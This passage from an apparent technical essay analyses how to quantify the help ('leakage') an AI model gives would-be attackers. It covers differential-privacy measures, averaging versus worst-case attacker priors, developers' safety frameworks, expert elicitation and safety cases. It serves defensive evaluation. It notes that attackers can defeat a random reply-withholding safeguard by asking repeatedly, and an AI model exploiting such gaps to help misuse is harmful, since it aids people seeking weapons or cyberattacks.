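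| | Expert, 0.90 on A | 0.90, 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

The second model doubles the chance of success for both the uniform guesser and the torn attacker, so the success ratio is the same for both. The error ratio differs because the torn attacker is now never wrong, while the uniform guesser is still wrong half the time. An attacker who is considering only two candidates gets the full benefit of a response that separates them, but one who also thinks C and D are plausible still can't rule those out.

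An attacker torn between the last few options may be a more realistic threat than one who guesses uniformly among all of them. A person who has spent weeks on a problem has often eliminated most of the possibilities and needs help with the last choice. A set of priors that covers only complete beginners and near-certain experts would leave this person out.

The two measures also give different limits for other attackers. For the expert using the first model, capacity gives a maximum chance of success of 2.8 × 0.90, or 2.52, which is not a useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Bayes security gives a minimum chance of error of 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.04, so the expert can be right at most 96% of the time, compared with the true figure of 90%.

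Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compared the limits on two simulated systems with ten secrets each. For each number of secrets the attacker had ruled out, they drew 1,000 random priors. As they expected, the capacity limit was closer to the truth when the attacker considered many secrets possible, and the Bayes security limit was generally closer when few remained. In one system, however, the Bayes security limit became loose for attackers with two candidates left, because these were often not the two secrets that were easiest to tell apart.

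### The single worst reply

Both ratios average over responses, so they can hide a rare but complete disclosure. Saeidian and colleagues compare two systems that each protect a secret with three equally likely values. Both systems raise the attacker's chance of success from one third to two thirds and have a capacity of ln 2. With the first, the attacker is never more than two-thirds sure of any value, but the second reveals the secret completely one time in six.

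A stricter measure takes the worst case over responses as well as over priors and goals. Zarrabian and Sadeghi show that this measure equals the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's probabilities under two different answers. Privacy researchers call a limit on this ratio local differential privacy. For the model that names the right answer 70% of the time, the largest ratio is 0.7 to 0.1, so the measure equals ln 7, or 1.95 nats.

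An attacker can approach this value but never reach it. The attacker who comes closest thinks an answer is almost impossible and then hears the model name it, which raises the belief nearly sevenfold but leaves it tiny. For the model that settles A against B, the worst case is infinite because the model never names A when B is correct. The same is true of any response that completely rules out an answer.

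Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe Bayes security and local differential privacy as two games. In the first, the attacker picks the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. In the second, the attacker also picks the output, which the researchers consider much harder to match to a realistic threat. A developer who worries about a model that discloses something once in 10,000 conversations might still want local differential privacy, the stricter measure, since many users can each try many times.

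### Does guarding against the best-informed attacker protect everyone?

Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether one person's record has changed. People often interpret this guarantee by imagining an attacker who already knows every record except one. If this attacker learns almost nothing more, it may seem that less informed attackers must learn even less.

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, show that when the records are independent, an attacker who knows none of them learns no more about any one record, on average, than an attacker who knows all the others.

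Suppose a database holds 100 yes-or-no records, coded as 1 or 0. Its owner publishes their average with enough random noise that changing one record makes any published figure at most 1.105 times as likely. An attacker who knows 99 of the records and gives the last one a 0.50 probability of being 1 can raise that probability to at most 0.525.

Cuff and Yu then suppose that every record is identical. An attacker who knows 99 records already knows the last one, so they learn nothing from the average. An attacker who knows none learns almost everything, because the true average is either 0 or 1 and, with the same noise, they guess it correctly 99.7% of the time. In a large enough database, the uninformed attacker learns about one bit, which is the most anyone can learn about a fair yes-or-no record. The noise can hide a change in one record, but here all 100 change together, so the evidence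 can reach a strength of about 22,000.

Something similar could happen with hazardous questions. Suppose 20 questions all depend on the same principle, and a model's reply reveals it. An attacker who knew none of the answers could learn all 20, while one who already knew 19 has probably worked out the principle and would learn nothing about the last one from the reply.

The correlation can also work in the other direction. Li, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage*, give an example with two yes-or-no records, again coded as 1 or 0. The owner publishes a noisy total of 2, and two attackers want to know whether the first record is 1. One knows only how the records are related, while the other also knows that the second record is 1.

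If the records always match, the first attacker becomes fairly confident and the second learns nothing new. If they always differ, neither learns anything from the total. The table covers the cases between these extremes, assuming noise that lets one record change an output's probability by a factor of at most 2.72.

| Chance that the records match | Uninformed attacker's belief, before and after | Log ratio, nats | Informed attacker's belief, before and after | Log ratio, nats |
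|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50, 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.50, 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.92 | 0.14 |

The uninformed attacker gains more when the two records usually match, but the informed attacker gains more when they usually differ, because knowing the second record had led them to expect the wrong value for the first. Li and colleagues note that earlier work identified the least informed attacker as the greatest threat, but its model covered only positive correlations.

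In Saeidian and colleagues' example of a yes-or-no secret, mentioned earlier, a misleading clue increases leakage. Without a clue, the output raises the attacker's belief in one value from 0.50 to 0.60, a factor of 6/5. After a helpful clue, the output raises that belief from 0.60 to 0.67, a factor of 10/9. After a misleading clue, it raises the belief from 0.40 to 0.50, a factor of 5/4.

The misled attacker also ends with the lowest belief, so IIL narrows the difference. It is 0.11 nats with no clue or a misleading clue, and 0.07 with a helpful clue. When leakage is measured as a log ratio, the worst-case attacker is often someone with bad information, so a developer has to decide whether correcting a mistaken attacker should count for more than informing an ignorant one.

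### The dispute over what differential privacy promises

Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that differential privacy gives too little protection when records are correlated. Saeidian and colleagues (2023) recount an example in which a medical database contains Bob's record and those of many other patients whose data match his perfectly. The usual noise can hide one record, but the matching records amplify Bob's effect on the results.

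Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proved that nobody can solve this by protecting against every possible prior. A mechanism that did so would have to make any two databases look nearly the same, even if they had no records in common. Cuff and Yu showed that such a mechanism limits the total information anyone can get from the database, including researchers with legitimate questions.

Some later frameworks therefore require designers to specify which priors they have in mind, so each contains a version of Φ. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish privacy lets experts in a field specify the secrets to protect and the beliefs attackers might hold. Bayesian differential privacy assumes a distribution for the database and covers attackers who know any subset of the other records. Li and colleagues likewise protect only against attackers whose beliefs fall within a chosen set, because they consider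 universal protection infeasible.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent every inference. It compares the outcome when a person's data is in the database with the outcome when it is not. In Dwork and Naor's standard illustration, an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone publishes the average heights of women of various nationalities, the attacker learns Gross's exact height. But the attacker would have learned it even if Gross had never given her data to anyone, so her participation did her no harm.

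Dwork and Naor used such cases to prove that no useful release can prevent every disclosure to attackers with arbitrary outside knowledge. On this view, Bob's case is not a failure either, since removing his record would barely change what an attacker could infer from the others. Saeidian and colleagues (2022) suggest that stating the original definition's assumptions about the attacker might have prevented the dispute. That seems right, because the two sides accept the mathematics and disagree mainly about which inferences count as a breach.

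### Where hazardous knowledge differs from a database

Differential privacy's defence, based on one person's participation, doesn't carry over well to misuse. Its closest equivalent is a comparison of what an attacker can do with and without the model, which the baseline in misuse leakage already provides. But differential privacy doesn't count the inference about Gross's height as a breach, although an attacker makes it by combining a harmless published fact with private knowledge. A measure of misuse has to count such inferences, because an attacker might use textbook replies in the same way to reach a hazardous answer.

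Privacy frameworks are also designed to allow the release of general facts. In their 2023 paper, Saeidian and colleagues protect details that vary between individual cases but allow the release of facts about a population. In their example, an insurer learns from a medical database how often smokers develop lung disease, then raises a smoker's premium. They don't consider this a breach, because the insurer could have reached the same conclusion from population facts alone. A hazardous answer is usually a general fact too, such as how a material behaves or how a program fails, so such a framework would treat much hazardous knowledge as safe to publish.

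To calculate the worst case using capacity, Bayes security or local differential privacy, an evaluator needs to know how often each response occurs under each possible secret. An engineer can measure this for a password checker by running it with different passwords and counting the outputs. An evaluator can't do this for a hazardous question, because only one answer is true and there is no way to sample the model's replies in a world where a different answer is correct.

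The missing probabilities exist only in what attackers expect the model would say if another answer were true, and a specialist and a beginner can expect different things. A set of priors for hazardous questions therefore has to describe how each attacker would interpret the replies, as well as how likely they thought the correct answer was beforehand.

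## Whether to report an average over plausible attackers or the worst case

Each attacker in a set has their own leakage figure, but developers and regulators usually want a single number. An evaluator can average the figures or report the largest. How much the choice matters depends on who is in the set and how much weight each attacker gets in the average.

### Averaging leakages and averaging priors

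To average leakage, the evaluator gives each type of attacker a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and calculates

average leakage = Σ weight × IIL

Suppose 90% of attackers are novices with a prior of 0.25, 10% are experts with a prior of 0.90, and a model raises both priors to 0.95. The leakage is 1.27 nats for each novice and 0.05 for each expert, so the average is 1.15 nats.

Averaging the priors first and calculating leakage once, for a single typical attacker, gives a result about 9% too low. The averaged prior is 0.315, which corresponds to 1.05 nats, but nobody in the population holds that prior.

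The gap arises because, with the final belief fixed, IIL depends on the prior through −ln p₀, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. This curve is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. The average of the two leakages lies on that line, while the leakage for the averaged prior lies on the curve below. If half the attackers were experts, the gap would widen to 0.18 nats (0.66 against 0.48).

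When attackers read the same reply and finish with different beliefs, averaging their priors first can instead overestimate average leakage. In a population split evenly between priors of 0.001 and 0.25, a reply with a strength of 10 leaks 0.44 nats on average. A single attacker with the averaged prior of about 0.13 would score 0.91 nats, because that prior is close to the peak of the fixed-evidence curve. Group scores still give a lower bound on average leakage, since they use people's averaged beliefs both before and after the replies. Calculating leakage for each type of attacker before averaging is safer.

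### What the weights count

The weights might stand for the number of users, the number of people who intend harm, or the harm each group could do. In the next table, experts are 10% of users but 25% of those who intend harm. As in the earlier example, experts can carry out a correct answer 80% of the time and novices 5% of the time.

| What the weights count (illustration) | Novices | Experts | Average leakage, nats |
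|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90% | 10% | 1.15 |
| People who intend harm | 75% | 25% | 0.96 |
| People who intend harm, scaled by ability to act | 16% | 84% | 0.24 |

User numbers are the easiest to collect but the least relevant, because nearly all users are harmless. A developer could lower the average without reducing the danger by signing up more specialists who already know the answers. Counting only people who intend harm avoids this problem, but developers know only about those they catch, who are probably less careful than the rest.

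The last row comes closest to what matters but needs the most guesswork. Its average still doesn't measure expected harm, because IIL contains a logarithm. To estimate expected harm, the evaluator should multiply each group's gain in probability by its ability to act, then average the products across groups. The product is 3.5 percentage points for a novice and 4 for an expert, so the model adds about 3.6 successes for every 100 people who intend harm.

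### When nobody knows who the attackers are

The usual argument for reporting the worst case is that nobody has a census of attackers, so the weights in any average are partly invented. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues warn that an analyst who assumes one prior will overestimate a system's security if the real prior allows more leakage.

But the worst case depends on guesses too. Lowering the floor on Φ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the largest possible IIL from 4.61 to 6.91 nats, while changing the share of novices from 90% to 75% lowers the average only from 1.15 to 0.96. Evaluators also know something about the population, including how beginners perform in trials, and reporting only the worst case discards what they know about how common each type of attacker is.

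### Attackers who select themselves

A second argument is that the people who would gain most from a model have the most reason to use it, so an average over everyone could understate the help that real attackers get. Risk analysts had a long dispute over a similar point after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006.

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choices of agent and target. Analysts then multiplied these probabilities and combined them with estimates of the consequences. DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) raised fundamental concerns, including one about how the assessment modelled terrorists' behaviour.

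Five members of the review committee explained the objection in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts using this method would have given small probabilities to that choice of target and to the use of planes, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. But terrorists will pick the best option they can see rather than choosing at random. The committee wanted models that calculate an attacker's best choice from their goals, so that the probability of an attack is a result of the analysis and not an input.

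The September 11 example is weaker evidence than it seems, because any one detailed scenario should have a small probability, and a thousand such scenarios can still add up to a large risk. The stronger objection to fixed probabilities is that they don't change when attackers learn something or respond to a defence.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims in their estimates. It also objected that the committee's models amounted to worst-case planning, because they assumed that attackers know which choices do the most damage. The US government could not always predict this, even after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that attackers expect, but DHS had no data on those.

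Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of expert probabilities in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), while accepting that terrorists may adapt to defences. Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, replied with a worked example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011).

In the example, everyone initially believes that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target has no protection. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender might protect only against that. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work, and switch. On Brown and Cox's figures, the expected deaths are:

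| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defender protects against B only | Defender splits the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means splitting the protection. A simple average of the three rows also favours splitting, by 136,000 deaths to 194,000. If the other two cases are equally likely, protecting only against B makes sense only when the defender is at least about two-thirds sure that the attacker can find out nothing. The original mistake was to consider a single attacker, and either an average or a worst case would have corrected it.

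They also suggest that better information can make attackers less dangerous, because an attacker who can check both plans will find 28% of the time that neither works, and give up. This reduces the number of attacks, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

Both sides' arguments apply to leakage. Weights taken from a model's current users play the same role as the DHS experts' probabilities, and they will be wrong if beginners learn that the model helps them and more of them try. But people decide whether to try based on the help they expect, which may differ from the help they would get. The misinformed beginner in the earlier example, with a prior of 0.02, gains the most, at 3.67 nats, but is nearly certain of a wrong answer and so has little reason to ask.

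### One success, and guarantees for everyone

For the most serious harms, one successful attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the relevant risk is the chance that at least one succeeds. That chance depends on how many attackers there are as well as on how much each one gains. If a model gives one specialist an extra 4% chance of success and each of 1,000 novices an extra 0.01%, the novices together have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one additional success. A developer who considered only the attacker who gains most would focus on the specialist, even though the novices together pose the greater risk.

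When successes are rare, the chance of at least one is close to the expected number of successes, which is the average gain multiplied by the number of attackers. So if a single success is important, that is a better reason to count attackers than to ignore the average.

The last argument for the worst case is a sound one when a developer offers a guarantee. A developer who promises that a model leaks no more than 0.1 nats has broken that promise if one attacker gets more, even if the average is lower. The guarantee still covers only attackers in the chosen set. The argument doesn't apply to estimates of how much harm a model will do, because those don't require a guarantee.

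### What an average hides

The average also has a weakness, because a small group can gain a great deal without raising it much. If 99% of attackers are experts and 1% are novices, the average in the running example is 0.06 nats, which is below a limit of 0.1, but each novice gains 1.27 nats. Among 10,000 attackers, 100 would be novices who got most of what they now know from the model.

The average is still the right figure for comparing costs and benefits. A developer choosing between two safeguards needs to know how much total harm each would prevent, and a sum over attackers gives that total if the evaluator sums the right quantity. But an average can look precise even when its weights are guesses. In the table above, the same leakages averaged 1.15 or 0.24 nats, depending on what the weights counted.

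### What it costs to cover one more attacker

The random safeguard mentioned earlier, which Glukhov and colleagues adapted from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys, shows the price of a worst-case limit. In the October 2024 version of their work, it passes on each reply with probability

t = min(ε / worst-case leakage, 1)

The random draw doesn't depend on what the reply contains, so the attacker learns nothing from the empty message that replaces a withheld reply. The expected leakage is then t times the original leakage, which can't exceed ε.

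With a limit of 0.1 nats, the results for the attackers in the earlier examples are:

| Attackers in the set | Largest leakage, nats | Replies passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 0.05 | 100% |
| Expert and novice | 1.27 | 8% |
| Expert, novice and misinformed beginner | 3.67 | 3% |

These figures use the leakage realised in one case as the expected leakage, which assumes that every unfiltered reply takes the attacker to exactly 0.95. A real model's expected leakage could be much lower, in which case the system could answer more often. Even so, adding one type of attacker to the set can turn a system that answers everything into one that rarely answers.

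Limiting the average instead of the worst case wouldn't always allow many more replies. With 90% novices, the average is 1.15 nats, and limiting it would allow 9% of replies, hardly more than limiting the worst case. With the weights scaled by ability to act, the average is 0.24 nats, and limiting it would allow 41%.

This loss affects everyone who uses the system. Glukhov and colleagues show that if empty messages are worthless to ordinary users, a question's expected usefulness falls in proportion to t. A student whose question is subject to the 8% rule gets 8% of the value the unrestricted model would have provided.

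The student could ask again, but so could an attacker. If each repeat brings a new random draw, a novice who asks 12 times has a 63% chance of getting the reply at least once, and the expected leakage rises to 0.8 nats, eight times the limit. The developer therefore has to take repeated questions into account. Glukhov and colleagues bound the total leakage over several exchanges by the single-exchange limit times the number of exchanges, plus a term for how much the exchanges depend on one another. To keep the total to 0.1 nats over six exchanges, the system could pass on only about 1.3% of replies, even if that extra term were zero.

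They argue that the extra term disappears under favourable assumptions, such as when the model's replies are fixed and not random. A developer shouldn't count on this. In the earlier example of an attacker with a prior of 0.001, each of three replies leaked 0.02 nats on its own, but together they leaked 3.11 nats.

Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a harmless user can learn about their own question under any safeguard that meets the worst-case condition. The limit is ε plus two amounts: how uncertain the answer to the user's question would remain if the hazardous question were answered, and how much the replies teach an attacker about harmless answers to the hazardous question.

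Someone asking about poetry loses little under this limit, because a hazardous answer contains almost no information about poems. A chemistry student might lose a lot if the answer they need largely follows from a hazardous one. The limit is the smallest value over every hazardous question and every prior in Φ, so adding attackers to the set can tighten it but never loosen it. It is only an upper bound on usefulness, and a crude safeguard such as the random one may fall far below it.

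Worst-case measures can also rule out useful settings in privacy engineering. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues tested a randomised method on census data and found that it kept the data 95% useful only at a setting that a designer would normally reject as unsafe under differential privacy. The same setting scored 0.99999 out of 1 on their own measure, Bayes security. They describe Bayes security as a middle ground between average and worst-case measures.

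### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

An evaluator who can't defend one set of weights may still be able to rule some out. Economists call it ambiguity when people don't know the probabilities. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn.

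No single probability can explain this. If black has less than an even chance in the second urn, red has more than an even chance, so a bet on red there should be the most attractive of all. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. If the second urn could hold between 30 and 70 black balls, either bet on it has a worst-case expected value of $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

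Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions acts as if they followed this rule. Three are standard, such as never preferring an option that is worse in every case. The fourth is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome never changes which one a person prefers. The fifth is a taste for hedging, which means that someone who likes two options equally likes a random mixture of them at least as much. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the second urn contains.

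Statisticians have a closely related rule called gamma-minimax. The analyst names a set of probability distributions, Γ, and picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. For leakage, Γ would contain the evaluator's possible weightings of attacker types. This set differs from Φ, which contains the attackers' own beliefs about a hazardous answer.

If the evaluator believes that novices make up between 50% and 90% of attackers, the average leakage lies between 0.66 and 1.15 nats, and the cautious figure is 1.15. The cautious figure is an ordinary average if Γ contains only one weighting, and the ordinary worst case of 1.27 if Γ contains every weighting, because the worst weighting puts all the weight on novices. Most evaluators probably know enough to choose a set between these extremes.

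The theorem shows that this approach is coherent, but it doesn't determine how large the set should be. A developer who assumes that nearly all attackers are experts can satisfy all five conditions even if that assumption is false.

### Minimax regret

Worst-case rules can be very cautious because they ignore what a person gives up by preparing for an unlikely disaster. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested looking instead at regret, the difference between the loss a person suffers and the smallest loss they could have had by knowing the facts. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

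In a hypothetical case, a developer can answer every question or only 8% of them. The losses in the table combine harm from misuse with lost usefulness, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss if attackers are experts | Loss if attackers are novices | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8.4 |
| Answer 8% | 10.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.1 |

A developer who wants to minimise the largest loss answers 8% of questions. One who wants to minimise the largest regret answers everything, because answering only 8% would waste more if the attackers were experts. A developer who averages the losses answers everything unless there is more than about a 52% chance that the attackers are novices.

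A drawback of using regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer adds a third policy with a loss of 12 if the attackers are experts and 5 if they are novices. The largest regrets become 15 for answering everything, 9.1 for answering 8% and 11 for the new policy. The developer now switches to answering 8%, although the losses of the first two policies are the same as before. A company could therefore affect the result by choosing which alternatives to include.

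### Quantiles, curves and separate figures

Another possibility is to report a quantile, such as the leakage that 95% of attackers don't exceed. Suppose 88% of attackers are novices, 10% are experts and 2% are misinformed beginners with a prior of 0.02. If everyone ends at 0.95, the average is 1.19 nats, the 95% figure is 1.27 and the worst case is 3.67. The quantile limits the influence of rare, extreme attackers, but calculating it still requires weights. It also doesn't reflect the size of the leakage beyond the cut-off. If the misinformed beginners had a prior of 0.001, their leakage would rise to 6.51 nats, but the 95% figure would stay at 1.27.

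The evaluator could instead publish leakage for every prior, as a curve. In the bioterrorism dispute, the committee and DHS disagreed about this kind of reporting. The committee wanted experts to give single probabilities instead of ranges, because the expected results would be the same. DHS replied that without the ranges, its leaders would have accepted a simple ranking of the agents as sound. The committee's mathematical point holds for quantities that change in proportion to each probability, but not for IIL, as the difference between 1.15 and 1.05 nats shows. An evaluator who replaces a range of priors with its average therefore changes the result as well as hiding the uncertainty.

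A curve of leakage against the prior can sometimes show which of two models leaks less without any weighting of the priors. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is at least as good under every prior in a set from one that is better only when judged by the worst of them. If all attackers read replies equally well, a model whose replies have a strength of 2 leaks less than one whose replies have a strength of 10 at every prior between 0 and 1, so people can rank the two models without agreeing on who the attackers are.

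The ranking is harder when the curves cross, or when attackers differ in how well they understand the replies. In the earlier comparison of a terse model with a clear one, the terse model leaked 0.10 nats to a beginner and 0.79 to a specialist, while the clear model leaked 0.86 to the beginner and 0.68 to the specialist. With separate figures for each type of attacker, a reader can work out that the terse model has the lower average unless specialists make up more than about seven in eight attackers. People who disagree about the exact share may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

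## How a chosen prior can be justified

People who agree on a leakage curve can still disagree about which attackers to assume when reading it. A developer can set the prior by policy, measure people who resemble the attacker, or ask experts what such a person could do. None of these methods involves observing a real attacker, so a published prior is only as convincing as the record of how the developer chose it.

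### Attackers defined by policy

In their safety frameworks, large AI developers describe which capabilities call for stronger safeguards and which attackers they have in mind. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the model's help is measured against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

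That text dates from April 2025. OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a further framework, this one for safety arguments about training.

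In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic used almost the same words in an earlier version, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

For new kinds of weapon, the policy describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it removes the team's need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

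Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes attackers by their resources. Its February 2025 version referred to a low-resourced actor, and the September 2025 version widened this to actors with low to medium resources.

Differences in how developers define a novice can change the prior. A physics graduate has a basic technical background, and so would count as a novice under Anthropic's definition, but might lack the relevant background that OpenAI's definition requires for biology. Resources are a poor guide to knowledge, since a wealthy attacker may know far less than a poor one with a doctorate.

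A written definition lets outsiders check whether a developer tested against the attacker it named and whether it later changed the description. The definition doesn't establish that real attackers match the description, or what to do when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

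Nuclear security has a longer history of specifying attackers in advance. Regulators write a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's security must defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public rule describes trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. The commission keeps operational details secret, and separate rules leave defence against enemy states to the government. Plants must hold off mock attacks by a force that matches the description.

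AI developers mostly write their own descriptions of the attacker. A regulator could stop them from choosing a convenient one, and it might have intelligence that companies lack. But it would still have to use judgement, and the companies would try to influence it. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for collecting the industry's views on a draft description of the threat to nuclear plants before finishing its own assessment. The changes that followed seemed to reflect what the industry thought it feasible to defend against.

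Unlike a design basis threat for physical security, one for misuse leakage would need to describe several attackers. Guards who can defeat a large, well-armed group can usually defeat a smaller one, so a single demanding description covers many attackers. But a limit on leakage to a specialist does not limit leakage to a beginner, who may learn far more from the same replies.

### Control groups as evidence

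A control group provides evidence for a prior, which a policy's definition does not. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the control group's results showed that virologists had overestimated beginners by a factor of about four and a half. It is still difficult to turn a control group's score into a prior for attackers, because participants may differ from attackers in who they are, how hard they try and how long they have.

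A prior estimated from a small group is very uncertain. Suppose 5 people out of 50 answer a hazardous question correctly without the model. If scores match beliefs, the prior is 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.22. For a final belief of 0.95, the leakage is 2.14 nats, but it could range from about 1.4 to 3.2 nats from uncertainty in the prior alone.

Recruiting more people narrows the interval without making the group more representative. Volunteers answer an advertisement, pass a screening and agree to supervision. Nobody can draw a random sample of people who intend mass harm, and it is unclear whether such people would be more or less capable than the volunteers.

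Paid participants differ from real attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A participant who gives up loses little, while a committed attacker might persist for a year. But the attacker also has to hide the work and can't ask a supervisor for help. Researchers could test the effect of motivation by offering some of the control group a much larger bonus for a correct answer. If the bonus made little difference to scores, low effort would be a less likely explanation for a low prior.

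The prior also depends on the time allowed, as in the earlier example of the expert given two days or two months. More time with the model can also raise the final belief, so results from a single deadline are weak evidence about an attacker who would keep working past it.

### Expert estimates

When no trial exists, evaluators can ask experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group would succeed at one step of an attack, creating and deploying malware. They gave the experts a baseline from professional forecasters, a 25% chance of success without a language model.

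The experts then looked at five security puzzles from a public benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. Their estimates imply a 30% to 35% chance of success with early 2025 models, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Seven experts completed the exercise in two separate groups, and the researchers dropped two who had misread the question. The remaining answers to the fourth puzzle show the effect of discussion.

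| Estimates for the fourth puzzle | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion made the estimates within each group more similar but widened the gap between the two groups. Someone who saw only one group might have mistaken its agreement for accuracy. Group A thought the model added about 33 percentage points to the 25% baseline, while Group B thought it added 8.

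Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. Group B thought that puzzles were a poor guide to messy real work, and that few people know how to use a model well. Participants also asked how skilled the criminals were with language models and how long they had, which the scenario should have specified. Part of the spread in the estimates may therefore come from experts imagining different attackers, and a fuller description could reduce it.

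In their later study of nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues defined the attackers more precisely, using an existing five-level scale of capability. Human experts estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company by a mid-level group. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people for this, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

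The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the assumed model became more capable. Experts who disagree with everyone else should arguably give wide ranges, but not all of them did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range varied from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third of it.

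The language model that role-played experts for the other scenarios also estimated this one, playing five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its quantity estimates were sometimes 70% lower, and the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for more capable AI. Five experts simulated by one model probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

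Narrow ranges can also change the estimate itself. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of causing $100 million. The expected damage is $10.9 million, but an estimator who ignores the unlikely case would put it at $1 million. A similar error seems to explain why AI appeared to reduce expected harm in two of the nine scenarios, where the simulated experts had replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones.

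Expert estimates are most useful when the evaluator publishes each person's answer and reasons, because readers can then see what the experts disagree about. The evaluator could also ask the same experts to predict control-group results they haven't seen, and give less weight to those who predict badly.

A weaker model without safeguards can be an inexpensive substitute for a non-expert. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measure uplift from such a baseline in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They kept only questions that their weak models usually got wrong, so the baseline is low partly because of how they selected the questions, and a person might fail on different ones.

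### A safety case built around a novice

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant and described the attacker in unusual detail. Their novice is one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

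They calculate expected harm instead of leakage:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers will spend, which Clymer and colleagues call willingness to pay. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without it. Safeguards are modelled as a delay, so a novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success than with an unrestricted assistant.

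The table applies this method to invented numbers. The safeguards delay every novice by two months, and an unrestricted assistant would give a 4% chance of success after ten months.

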